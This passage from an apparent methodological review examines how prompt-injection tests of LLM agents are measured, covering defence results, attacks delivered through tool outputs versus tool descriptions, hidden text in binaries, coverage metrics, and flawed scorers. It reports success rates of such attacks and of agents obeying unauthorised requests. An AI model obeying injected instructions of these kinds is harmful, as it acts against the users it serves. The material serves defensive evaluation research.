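| MELON | 10 | 17 |
| CaMeL | 28 | 0 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 44 | 1 |

The same number of attacks succeeded against PromptArmor and MELON, but ten of the attacks on MELON never reached the agent. Meta-SecAlign, a small model trained to ignore instructions in data, let only one attack through. That is 2.1% of the 48 attacks, but 25% of the four that Wang and colleagues did not exclude as missed.

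CaMeL's 0% is harder to interpret. In this defence, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model extracts values from tool results without seeing the request. The agent therefore follows a different route from the clean run used to place the attacks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, none of the 45 attacks reached its position, and CaMeL again scored 0%. Even a delivered attack may have had no effect, because the code connecting CaMeL to the benchmark sometimes passed on the original data instead of the altered text. Wang and colleagues point this out and do not present the 0% as evidence that CaMeL resisted every attack.

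CaMeL is designed to keep hostile text away from the model. It is fair to credit the whole system for this, but the protection matters only if the system can still complete its tasks. Without any attack, CaMeL scored 33.7% on the AppWorld tasks, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent, and it completed none of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

Wang and colleagues began MetaPI with 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks and finished with 183 attacks on 107 of the 150 tasks. They report that some of the other 43 tasks had no text that an outsider could plausibly have written, and that for others the software failed to produce a complete clean run or a valid attack. MetaPI's results therefore cover only the 107 tasks, which may be easier to attack than the rest.

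Each of INFUSE's 40 tasks lists the places where hostile text could go, and each of its 56 attacks lists the places it needs. The software runs only the pairs that match. Running every pair would take 2,240 runs per model, or 42,560 for 19 models. Nguyen and colleagues collected 26,220 runs without defences, ranging from 94 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 1,977 for Gemma 3 12B.

They publish the number of models and runs for each task and leave missing combinations blank instead of estimating them. One bug-fixing task has 314 runs from 12 models, while one security task has 742 runs from all 19. A low count can mean that few attacks fitted the task or that nobody ran them, and the totals do not show which. The difference affects how coverage is measured, because a cell is removed from the denominator if the attack does not fit the task but counts as a gap if nobody ran the attack.

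Two further details of INFUSE show why counts of attack runs need checking. Its 41,824 attack runs, with and without defences, include 972 that recorded no API call, so no model made a decision in those runs unless the log is incomplete. The software can insert hostile text at the start, middle or end of a file, but 50 of the 56 attacks put it at the end and none put it in the middle. Finding out how a model treats a hostile line halfway down a long file would require new tests.

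### The same attack through two channels

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether models react to hostile text in the same way wherever it appears. If they did, a tester could fill in one column of the table and assume the rest. The researchers ran 13 models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks. They gave the agent an extra, attacker-controlled tool and placed the hostile text either in the tool's output or in its description, which the model receives along with the list of tools. They used byte-identical text in both places and kept the tasks, harness and scoring rule the same.

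Averaged over all models, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool output and 31.5% through tool descriptions, but for some models the two rates differed greatly, and not always in the same direction. The attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Against GPT-5.4, all 403 attacks through tool output failed, but 29.4% of those through descriptions succeeded, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

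The choice of channel therefore changes which model looks safer. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order between the two channels. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so the ranking based on tool output barely predicted the ranking based on descriptions. The exact share is uncertain because some swaps are between models with nearly equal scores, and many scores rest on as few as 25 runs for a set of tasks.

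For most models, testing only tool output hid little risk. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate through tool output with its rate through the worse of the two channels. The mean difference was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the total. A tester cannot tell in advance whether a model is one of these exceptions.

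The agent always sees a tool's description, which is in the prompt from the start, but it sees the tool's output only if it calls the tool. Sakib and colleagues calculate success per attempted attack, so GPT-5.4's zero attack success rate through tool output could mean that the model ignored the hostile text or that it rarely called the tool. This difference in exposure cannot explain GPT-4.1's result, because attacks on that model succeeded less often through the channel where it always received the text.

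The results also come from essentially one hostile text with a different goal filled in each time. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 had the same weak channels as before, but Llama 3.3 70B went from being weaker against tool output to being weaker against descriptions. A model's weak channel may therefore also depend on the tasks and the harness.

Defences show the same pattern. On banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request after each tool result cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%, while the rate for attacks through tool descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. Filtering out tools that seemed unnecessary for the task stopped every attack on both channels, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

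### Other measures of coverage

Software engineers have measured test coverage for decades, usually as the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. Xiong and colleagues applied these measures to the LLM-dependent code of the ten agents they studied, which include OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw. On average, the developers' own tests ran 44.27% of the lines in this code and 41.18% of the branches. Line coverage ranged from 5.39% in RD-Agent to 92.83% in Kimi Code.

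A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so Xiong and colleagues also introduced small artificial faults into the code. The mutation score, the share of these faults that made at least one test fail, averaged 33.60%.

The tests exercised every outcome of only nine of the 51 sampled conditions that handle error recovery (17.65%), compared with 38.18% of those that handle tool actions. Coverage was lower only for the conditions that control the course of a run (14.29%). Xiong and colleagues suggest that these conditions depend on what happened earlier in a run, which is hard to recreate in a short test.

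High code coverage does not mean that tests cover the model's choices. The developers' tests replace the model with prepared replies, so they show whether the harness handles a given reply correctly, not which reply a model would give. Tests could run every branch of the invoice assistant's harness without showing whether any model would pay B. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids using branch coverage to guide security tests for a similar reason. Reading a file and overwriting it can run the same harness code, although the consequences for the user are completely different.

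Code coverage still matters to an adversarial tester, because a simulated fault sends the run into the error-handling code that developers test least. A bug there can look like a bad decision by the model. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that found 88 previously unknown bugs in LLM-based agents, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its harness masks passwords and other secrets before saving a run's history, but it missed secrets inside nested lists. A tester who searched the saved files for leaked secrets could have blamed the model for the harness's bug.

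VeriGrey measures coverage by the sequence of tools that the agent calls. It starts with simple injected instructions, rewrites them repeatedly, and keeps the versions that produce a new sequence. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, it was 33% more effective at finding injection vulnerabilities than a method that ignores how the agent behaves along the way. It found fewer vulnerabilities when the researchers switched off the feedback from tool sequences, which suggests that new sequences help reveal new vulnerabilities.

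However, a sequence of tool names omits the arguments. Paying A and paying B produce the same sequence, and if an agent's only tool is a shell, all sessions with the same number of calls produce the same sequence. VeriGrey uses sequences to guide a search and does not estimate how many remain undiscovered, so the number it finds does not show what fraction has been covered.

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay does try to estimate a share. Its measure has five parts, each between 0 and 1, for the tools called, the paths taken, the distinct states reached, the extreme argument values tried, and the models tested. The overall score is their geometric mean, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. The tool part is a simple fraction, such as three tools called out of ten. Nobody knows the total number of possible paths, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they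 have not yet seen:

$$|\mathcal{P}_{\text{est}}| \approx d + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2},$$

where $d$ is the number of distinct paths observed, $f_1$ is the number seen exactly once, and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If a tester has seen 30 paths, 12 of them once and four of them twice, the estimated total is 48 and path coverage is 62.5%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 52 and coverage falls to 59.5%, although the tester has learned more. Bhardwaj notes that such drops can occur in small samples.

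A more serious problem for adversarial testing is that the formula assumes future runs will resemble past ones, but an attacker looks for a rare path and then takes it every time. The formula's five parts also don't record attack channels or exposure, so a test suite with no attacks could get a high score.

Checking a suite against a list of possible failures is another way to measure coverage. INFUSE's 56 attacks fall into five categories of harm: stealing data, altering data without permission, gaining extra privileges, damaging the system or its safeguards, and installing malicious software. Using such a list prevents a suite from testing data theft 50 times without ever testing sabotage. The list does not show at which decision each attack took effect, and it omits harms its writers did not think of.

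### What partial coverage can support

No adversarial test can cover every decision an open-ended agent might face or every way an attacker could word a hostile note, so requiring complete coverage would make every such test invalid.

A test needs to cover only what its conclusion claims. In the invoice example, the tester can say that the model read an attack before the decision in seven of the 12 listed cells, and report the number of exposed runs and successes for each. One success in any of the seven refutes the claim that the agent resists attacks of this kind. A cell with no successes supports an upper bound on the success rate of the attacks used there. The test provides no direct evidence about the other five cells, and the results of Sakib and colleagues are a reason not to infer their results from neighbouring cells.

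Combining cells can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each of the seven cells had 20 exposed runs and no successes, the combined 140 runs would give an upper bound of 2.1% on the average success rate across the cells. But that average would be only 2% if one cell had a true success rate of 14% and the others zero. An attacker who knew this would use the weak cell every time, so the upper bound for each cell, 13.9%, is more relevant to security.

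A coverage figure such as 7/12 means little without the list of decision points used to calculate it. A tester could raise the figure by leaving out decision points that are hard to test or by merging two into one, while a tester who honestly adds a newly discovered one lowers it until that point is tested. Coverage figures for two agents are comparable only if both use the same list, which is seldom possible when the agents have different tools.

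When there isn't enough money to fill every gap, testers can decide which to fill first by considering the possible damage at each decision or by running a small trial on every channel. Sakib and colleagues simulated a tester who tries five attacks on each of two channels, then runs the rest on whichever looked weaker. This tester would have found an attack success rate of 44.1%, compared with 37.5% from testing tool output alone and 46.5% from knowing the weaker channel in advance. Guessing a model's weaker channel from other developers' models gave only 30.5%, so the trial has to use the model that the claim is about.

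## Whether the measured dependence can carry information

The test may have only one possible result even when a hostile note reaches the invoice assistant in every run and the model makes every payment decision itself. For example, if the scorer gives the same mark whoever receives the money, a model that obeys every note gets the same attack success rate as a model that obeys none.

### Degenerate decisions

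A decision is informative only if the agent's choice varies, $\mathrm{Var}(A) > 0$, and at least two actions lead to different expected scores. A decision that fails either condition is degenerate, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect "non-identified, not merely low-powered". A low-powered test has too few runs, which can be fixed by adding more. An effect is non-identified if different models would produce the same data, so one cannot tell from the data which model is correct.

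A choice between paying A and paying B shows the difference. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the agent pays B when the note is present and $p_0$ the probability when it is absent. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average scores that follow from each payment. If the note affects the score only through the payment, the difference between attacked and clean runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0] = (p_1 - p_0)(\mu_B - \mu_A).$$

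The tester wants to know $p_1 - p_0$ but can estimate only its product with $\mu_A - \mu_B$ from the scores. If $\mu_A = \mu_B$, the product is zero for every agent. More runs would then narrow the confidence interval around zero but provide no information about $p_1 - p_0$.

The product is also zero if the agent never pays B during the test, but more runs can help. If the true probability of paying B is small but positive, a large enough test will eventually include a payment to B.

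In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) describe two runs in which an agent acted very differently but received the same score. Their benchmark, BackDrop, adds hazards such as planted instructions and failed writes to AppWorld tasks. In one task, the agent must send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment returns an error although the money has already gone through. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 checked its past payments and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In another, it paid the first coworker twice. Both runs met all 11 of the task's requirements because AppWorld's evaluator checks who received money and whether each payment was $200, but not whether anyone was paid twice. Lia and Dipta caught the second payment because their grader also searches the log for repeated writes.

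### Forcing the action

The condition on scores compares runs in which the agent happened to choose one action with runs in which it chose another. This comparison can suggest an effect that doesn't exist or hide one that does. For example, an assistant might ask the user mainly about badly scanned invoices, which often lead to payment errors. Asking would then correlate with errors without causing any.

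Another assistant might ask the user whenever an invoice contains a strange instruction and pay immediately otherwise. This choice matters, because paying the strange invoices immediately could have sent money to B. The effect doesn't show in the average scores, which are the same for both actions because the attacker never receives any money.

The tester therefore needs the average score when something other than the model sets the action, which statisticians write as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(a)]$. The tester can measure it by pausing the run at a decision point, copying the environment, and forcing a different action in each copy. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. They sorted the agent's options into asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change, and making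 an irreversible change. In each copy, they restricted the model's next turn to one of these, then let the model finish the task freely. Trying every legal option gave 3,115 outcomes, which they scored for success, interaction cost and serious errors.

The choice mattered on average. A rule that always asked the user scored 0.165 below the best rule of this kind, on a scale where success earns one point and costs and errors reduce the total.

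The results for individual decisions were much less stable. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure three times, changing only the random seed, and the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points the repeats shared. Some of these changes were probably between actions with nearly equal scores, but one forced run per action is still not enough to show that a particular decision matters. The forced action also lasts only one turn, and the model can sometimes undo it, so the decision looks less important than it would if the model could not recover.

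For the invoice assistant, a few forced payments to A and B would show whether the scorer distinguishes them. Testing whether asking the user first matters would take many more runs, because the result depends on the invoice and on what happens next.

### An option that no model chose

Zhang and colleagues tested whether faults that become more frequent during a run do more harm than faults at a constant rate with the same average. They used ComtradeBench's L1 setting, where the model decides only whether to retry or skip a page after a fault. Three models each ran 20 seeds under each condition. None of them skipped a page in any of the 120 episodes, and the average difference between the conditions was 0.000 for all three.

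A simulation estimated that 20 seeds would give a 99.8% chance of detecting a large effect. The simulation put the effect directly into the scores, so it showed that the statistical test could detect a large difference but did not show that the models' choices could produce one.

The three models skipped in none of the 120 episodes, so if they share one rate of skipping, its 95% upper bound is about 2.5%. For a single model, with no skips in 40 episodes, the bound is 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues say that no sample size can repair this experiment, but that is strictly true only if the probability of skipping is zero.

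If a model never chooses an option that it had good reason to choose, that is a finding about the model. In this experiment, the models had no good reason to skip a page, because retries carried no penalty and skipping could only lose records. When Zhang and colleagues limited the number of requests, the same three models skipped 38 times over 120 episodes.

The choice between skipping and retrying now varied, but in one condition it still didn't affect the share of records collected. The agent had eight requests for five pages, and when faults were becoming more frequent, the harness took away three requests partway through. With no requests to spare, the agent lost one page to a fault whether it skipped that page or retried it with a request it needed for another. Llama 3.3 70B skipped six times in this condition and GPT-5 nine times, but on each seed they collected the same share of records.

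Compared with constant faults, increasing faults reduced the share of records collected by 0.087 for Llama, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.046 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.096 for a script that always retried. Adversity therefore had a clear effect, but most of it followed arithmetically from the faults and would apply to any agent.

When the agent had four spare requests after the cut, the effect was negligible for all three models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this decision distinguishes between models only when requests are scarce but not exhausted. Under constant faults, where the agent kept three spare requests, Llama skipped once in 20 episodes and collected 82.3% of the records, while Claude skipped seven times and collected 77.4%.

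A choice that never varies can still be informative, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They trained a small model, called a controller, to choose what kind of action an agent should take next. They then built 24 pairs of cases in which the agent lacked a fact. In one case of each pair, the agent could look the fact up, and in the other only the user knew it. The controller preferred looking the fact up to asking the user in all 48 cases, so it got none of the pairs right. Because the better choice changed within each pair, this result shows that the controller's preference did not depend on where the information was.

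### The entropy ceiling

A choice that varies in only two runs out of a hundred satisfies $\mathrm{Var}(A) > 0$, but it carries very little information. Mutual information measures how much the action reveals about whether the attack was present:

$$I(Z;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid Z), \qquad H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

The entropy $H(A)$ measures how unpredictable the agent's action is. It is 0 bits if the agent always does the same thing and 1 bit if it chooses equally often between two actions. $H(A \mid Z)$ is the average unpredictability that remains once the tester knows whether the run contained the attack. The mutual information is $H(A) - H(A \mid Z)$, and since $H(A \mid Z)$ cannot be negative, the mutual information cannot exceed $H(A)$.

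If an agent pays A in 98% of all runs and B in the other 2%, the ceiling is

$$H(A) = -0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}.$$

Most tests cannot reach even 0.14 bits. Suppose the agent pays B in 2% of all runs, half the runs contain the attack, and the agent pays B only in those. It then pays B in 4% of the attacked runs. The dependence is as strong as these frequencies allow, but the mutual information is only 0.02 bits. To reach 0.14 bits, the tester would have to attack only 2% of the runs and succeed every time.

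The entropy must be calculated over clean and attacked runs together. An agent that always pays A in clean runs and B in attacked runs never varies within either condition, but the attack completely determines its action. With equal numbers of clean and attacked runs, both the entropy and the mutual information are 1 bit.

The risk can be high even when the ceiling is low. An attack that diverts 4% of payments could be very expensive, though it amounts to only 0.02 bits. The ceiling limits what else a tester can learn from the runs. In 200 runs, 2% is four payments to B, so any claim about which wording or kind of invoice caused them has only those four cases as evidence.

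If the attack $Z$ affects the score $Y$ only through the agent's action $A$, the score cannot contain more information about the attack than the action does. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(Z;Y) \leq I(Z;A)$. If every action leads to the same score, $I(Z;Y)$ is zero however much the actions vary.

### Rules with no conflict to settle

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied simulations in which several agents act at the same time, in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*. If two agents ask to move to the same position, the software needs a rule to settle the conflict. The researchers compared five rules: rejecting every contender, handling requests one at a time in order of arrival, giving priority by a fixed ID, drawing random tickets, and rotating priority between agents.

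The choice of rule had a large effect when scripted agents often got in each other's way. When six agents had to pass through a doorway, 31.25% reached their goals if the software rejected all contenders and 90.28% if it used random tickets. When four agents had to visit the same central position and return, none finished under the rejection rule and all finished under the other four rules.

Chen and colleagues then applied the rules to 30 stored runs of language-model agents. They could reconstruct 971 of the 1,080 time steps, which contained 5,379 model proposals and only three fallbacks. In all 36,135 one-step comparisons, the five rules left the agents in identical positions.

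The rules differ only in how they settle conflicts between valid requests for the same position. The agents moved only 150 times in the reconstructed steps, and no such conflict occurred, so the rules had to give the same result. The matching results are therefore not evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter for such agents, and Chen and colleagues claim no benefit for any rule from these runs. In a later live trial, two agents did compete for a position once, but a server error ended the trial after six steps.

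The low number of fallbacks shows that the models made nearly all the decisions, but none of those decisions tested the rules. Ownership and informativeness are therefore separate requirements. Similarly, if a tester compares three guards on runs in which the model never proposes a harmful payment, all three will have a perfect record, as would a system with no guard.

### A controller that always handed off

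Liu and colleagues also trained controllers on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the agent can hand the customer over to a human. The controllers chose to hand over at all 5,681 decisions in the retail tests and all 1,090 in the airline tests. From this result alone, a reader might conclude that the controllers had learned nothing or had become extremely cautious.

The cause was how the researchers had produced the training scores. As on ToolSandbox, they copied the environment at each decision point and forced each action in turn, but this time they stopped the copies after a fixed number of turns to save computing time. τ²-bench's evaluator gives zero to any run that neither the agent nor the user has ended. Handing over ends a run immediately, so it was the only action that could score above zero, and the controllers learned this from the scores.

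The total of 6,771 decisions also makes the evidence look larger than it is, because the researchers reused 873 distinct decision points across 40 splits of the data into training and test sets. More splits would have shown the same pattern.

In this case, forcing the actions alone would not have exposed the problem, because handing over did score higher than the alternatives. A tester also needs to check that the difference has the right cause, for example by forcing a sequence of actions that solves the customer's problem and seeing whether it gets full marks. In the shortened runs, any solution that needed more turns than the runs allowed would have scored zero.

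Liu and colleagues considered marking the shortened runs as ended by the agent, which would have made the evaluator grade them. They decided against it because the agent had not chosen to end those runs, so the new scores would have been fabricated. They propose either letting every run finish or grading the shortened runs on the database state and the actions taken, and reporting that grade as partial credit. They have done neither, and they draw no conclusion about whether their method works on τ²-bench.

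### Checking the scorer

Testers can check a scorer without running an agent by giving it submissions of known quality. These should include a correct submission, an empty one, and a fabricated one in the right format. Zhang and colleagues pass a scorer only if the correct submission outscores every worse one by more than the scorer's resolution.

ComtradeBench's original scorer failed this test, but the researchers found that most other benchmarks check the content of a submission. On 400 tasks with five submissions each, the scorer for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write tool calls correctly, accepted every correct call and rejected all the others. The scorer for GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, rejected all five fabricated answers the researchers tried.

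Zhang and colleagues classified nine benchmarks and found that only ComtradeBench graded form alone. ToolBench, another of the nine, uses a language model as the judge and has no reference answers, so a plausible fabrication could pass. The researchers ran submissions through only four of the scorers and classified the other five by reading their code.

Shao and colleagues found a more obvious failure in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks. An agent asked to summarise a book chapter opened the file and stopped without writing anything. The harness's check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scorer gave it full marks. When the researchers made a valid submission a condition for credit, the score fell by 1.00, the whole range of the scale. The agent had not tried to cheat. The researchers picked this run for review because it looked suspicious, so it doesn't show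 how common the fault is.

A scorer can also be stuck at zero. In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work, Shao and colleagues found inconsistent configuration settings that could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. If a score counts successful attacks, the same fault would make every agent look perfectly secure.

Faulty scorers can create differences as well as hide them. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of increasing and constant faults as originally planned, with the L2 harness and the original scorer. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower under increasing faults ($p = 0.034$), which met the success criterion they had set beforehand. But the records it submitted were equally correct under both conditions, and the whole difference came from parts of the rubric that do not measure correctness.

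For the invoice test, the equivalent check uses four handmade logs: a payment to A, a payment to B, a blocked payment to B, and no payment. Only the completed payment to B should count as a successful attack.

### Running scripted agents

Scripted agents test the rest of the system, and the simplest one does nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that it passes five of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench because those tasks require no change to the database and no particular answer. In a prompt injection test, this agent should have an attack success rate of zero, so the tester also needs to check that it fails the user's task.

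Lia and Dipta used such a script to test whether their hazards changed the score directly. Planting a hostile email adds a record to the starting database, and AppWorld's evaluator checks the database for changes. The new record could therefore satisfy or break one of the task's requirements before the agent acted. The attack would then affect the score without going through the agent's action, and neither the product formula nor the data-processing inequality would apply.

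They ran the do-nothing script on all 3,678 variants of their 618 tasks and checked that it failed exactly the same requirements as on the original task. One further scenario failed this check in every version, so they removed it. The check could still miss a planted record that interferes only after the agent has acted.

A second kind of script always chooses the same option. Zhang and colleagues recommend running three scripts before paying for any model runs: one that always retries, one that always skips, and one that takes the remaining requests into account. If all three get the same score, the decision is degenerate. For prompt injection, the tester can use a script that obeys every hostile note. If its attack success rate is well below 100%, something in the harness is blocking the attack or the scorer is missing successful attacks.

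A grader that looks for several kinds of failure needs to be tested on runs whose failures are already known. BackDrop's grader looks for seven kinds, including following injected text and repeating a write without checking. Lia and Dipta scripted 21 such test runs, and the grader classified all of them correctly. However, that is only three runs per kind of failure on average, and real models may fail in ways that the scripts do not. Two language models also read complete runs and agreed with at least 95% of the grader's verdicts.

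A script that obeys every note shows that the test can record a successful attack, but not that the attack is strong enough to influence a real model. Results from other models can help show that it is. In BackDrop runs with all the hazards present, GLM-5 followed the injected text in 33% of the runs in which it read that text, compared with 1% for GPT-6 Astra and 0%, after rounding, for Claude Fable 5.1. Because the attacks worked on some models, the near-constant behaviour of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that they resist this kind of text, but weak evidence that they resist other hazards. When one of the user's contacts asked for a change to the task without the authority to do so, Claude Fable 5.1 complied in 37% of the runs in which it read the request, and GPT-6 Astra in 20%.

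## Separating the attack's effect from error and chance

Even if the attack reaches the model, the choice matters and the scorer works, a wrong action doesn't show that the attack caused it, because agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them.

Many tests score outcomes that also happen without an attack, such as approving a bad invoice, recommending the wrong product or deleting a file the user needed. The tester has to find out how often these would have happened anyway. This matters less when the outcome is very unlikely without the attack. An invoice assistant, for example, will almost never pay an attacker's account by accident, since the account number doesn't appear in a clean run.

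### Four matched conditions

Suppose the assistant must approve or reject 200 invoices, and an attacker adds a note to each one arguing for the wrong decision. The tester runs every invoice under four conditions.

- **Clean run:** the invoice has no added note.
- **Repeated clean run:** the tester runs the same invoice again and changes nothing. Any difference from the first run is chance.
- **Harmless note:** the invoice has a note of similar length in the same place, but the note doesn't argue for anything. A higher error rate than in the clean runs is the effect of adding text.
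- **Hostile note:** the invoice has the attacker's note. A higher error rate than with the harmless note is the effect of what the attacker wrote.

Everything else must stay the same, including the model, the harness and the time limits, and the harness must not supply fallbacks more often in one condition than in another.

| Condition | Wrong decisions out of 200 | Right in first clean run, now wrong (of 140) | Wrong in first clean run, now right (of 60) |
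|---|---|---|---|
| First clean run | 60 | – | – |
| Repeated clean run | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless note | 66 | 15 | 9 |
| Hostile note | 84 | 28 | 4 |

A tester could report at least three figures for the attack. The error rate under attack is 84/200, or 42%. The net effect is the rise from 60 errors without the attack to 84 with it, or 12 percentage points. The flip rate is the share of initially correct decisions that became wrong, 28/140, or 20%.

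The 42% is a poor measure of the attack, because the assistant was already wrong on 30% of the invoices. The other two figures are connected. If $e$ is the clean error rate, $f$ the flip rate and $r$ the share of wrong decisions that become right, then

$$\text{net effect} = (1-e)f - er = 0.7 \times 0.20 - 0.3 \times 0.067 = 0.12.$$

The net effect therefore depends on the agent's error rate in clean runs, and two agents with the same $f$ and $r$ will have different net effects if those error rates differ.

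### Subtracting the flips that happen anyway

The 20% flip rate overstates the attack's effect. The tester selected the 140 invoices because the assistant got them right once, but it got some right by luck. In the repeated clean run, the assistant got ten of them wrong without any attack, a flip rate of 7.1%. Subtracting this leaves 12.9 percentage points for the attack.

The harmless note flipped 15 decisions, five more than repetition alone, so added text accounts for 3.6 of those 12.9 points and the hostile content for the other 9.3. A buyer who wants to know what an attacker could do to the assistant needs the full 12.9-point figure, because a real attacker also has to add text. The 9.3-point figure is for a researcher who wants to know whether the hostile content itself affected the model's decisions.

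The net effect needs no such correction, because chance flips go in both directions and cancel on average between two clean runs. Compared with the repeated clean run, the attack caused 18 more flips from right to wrong and six fewer from wrong to right, which together make up the 24 extra errors.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses the same fact. It compares how many invoices changed result in each direction and ignores those that didn't change. Here 28 changed in one direction and four in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 tests. The test doesn't show which of the 28 changes the attack caused. To find that out, the tester would have to run each invoice many times with and without the note.

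The rate of chance flips varies widely between systems. GPT-4o succeeded in 14 of 30 runs of ComtradeBench's duplicates task. If a tester repeated those 14 runs with an attack that did nothing, about 53% would fail, and every failure would count as a flip. Chance flips were much rarer in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026), which tested two models that make single decisions for a harness, such as which tool to call. When Li reran 420 cases, one model changed none of its decisions and the other changed one. In a rerun a day later, the second model changed five of 1,080.

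An agent that takes many steps has more chances to diverge than a model that answers once, so a tester can't use a simpler system's results to estimate how often the agent's outcomes flip between identical runs. Repeating each run once may not be enough to estimate the agent's rate, because 10 flips out of 140 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 13%.

### Scores that mix manipulation with incompetence

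*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether agents that advise a user can be swayed by people with other interests. In one part of the benchmark, the agent chooses between options such as financial products, and the evidence includes manipulative material such as fake expert endorsements. The decision score is the share of cases in which the agent picks the option that the clean evidence supports. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.9%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 53.7%.

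When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B further training in mathematics, its score for choosing financial products under manipulation fell to 44.8%. The model may have become easier to manipulate or just worse at these decisions. Either change could produce the same score, so the score alone does not measure how often manipulation worked.

A second measure helps a little. It uses a judge model to check whether the clean evidence supports each reason the agent states. After Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist manipulation, 98.6% of its reasons passed this check on average, but only 71.3% of its decisions were right. The clean evidence must therefore have supported most of the reasons it gave for wrong decisions too. Huang and colleagues call this "decision drift" and describe it as faulty reasoning over genuine evidence. However, a model's stated reasons are not always the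 ones that determined its decision. A more direct check is to run the same model on the clean evidence, which the benchmark includes for every case, and count how many of the errors still occur.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into its benchmark, although it tests ordinary faults rather than attacks. Each altered task has a clean version for comparison, and the alteration removes something from one of the agent's inputs, adds something irrelevant or makes something incorrect. Across ten models, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which tests work across several software applications.

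Comparing scores with those on the clean twins changes the conclusion about individual models. On APEX-Agents, the alterations lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 41 points, from 88.0 to 47.0, and Kimi-K3's by only one point, from 40.0 to 39.0. The altered tasks alone would make Kimi-K3 look more fragile, because it scored lower on them.

Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair to the altered input, since the harness and grader are the same for both. This is reasonable for an average over many pairs but not for a single pair, because the agent might have failed a second clean run too. They also examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the clean version, and found that the model rarely questioned the altered input. For the same reason, some of these 30 failures may have had nothing to do with the alteration.

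### Choosing the harmless content

For the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, irrelevant text was the most harmful of AgentPerturb's three types of alteration on APEX-Agents. An attack that makes the context longer and more confusing could therefore lower scores even if the model ignores the attack's instructions.

*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that adds one sentence, meant to be true but misleading, to the evidence for a biomedical question or a check for security flaws in code. The control adds a neutral restatement of the same evidence instead. With three attempts per case, the misleading sentences overturned 46.0% of answers and the neutral ones 19.5%. The 26.5-point difference is good evidence that the misleading content matters, but without the control, a reader would have attributed the full 46.0% to that content.

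A harmless text must also suit the place where the tester puts it. In the first version of Li's study, prompt-injection detectors seemed to raise more false alarms when a harmless text arrived in a tool's output than when it came from the user. For a general language model used as a detector, the false-alarm rate was 3.3% when the text came from the user and 25.0% when it arrived in a tool's output. But the harmless texts were short search queries, which look odd as the body of an email. Li repeated the test with passages that naturally appear in tool outputs, and the same model raised no false alarms in either position. For the invoice test, a line about delivery times would be a better control than a paragraph from a novel.

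### Controls that must show an effect

A guard that blocks everything will stop every attack. To rule out such a guard, the tester needs a positive control, a case built so that a working test must show an effect.

In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) used several kinds of control to study language models that help analysts examine suspicious programs. The attacker hides text in a program, hoping the model will obey the text or accept it as evidence. Each program has a clean version, a version with harmless added content and a hostile version, and checks confirm that the designated behaviour is the same in all three.

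In a test of two models on 20 new programs, the models proposed the attacker's unsafe action in 35 of 40 hostile cases (87.5%) and in none of the 40 clean cases. Zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.2% in clean cases, so ordinary error can explain very little of the rate in hostile cases. The 35 successes are also a positive control, showing that the attack can work when nothing stops it.

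Presenting the program's text to the model only as data reduced the unsafe proposals to 15. A guard outside the model then refused all 15 but authorised all 40 matching requests from the analyst.

Santos-Grueiro compared two further guards that check whether claims in a draft report have enough support. Both received identical drafts, so chance variation in the model's writing could not contribute to the difference between them. One accepted 23 of 40 false claims because it counted copies of the same evidence separately. The other grouped the copies and accepted none. Both kept all 40 well-supported claims.

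### Right actions that rest on the wrong evidence

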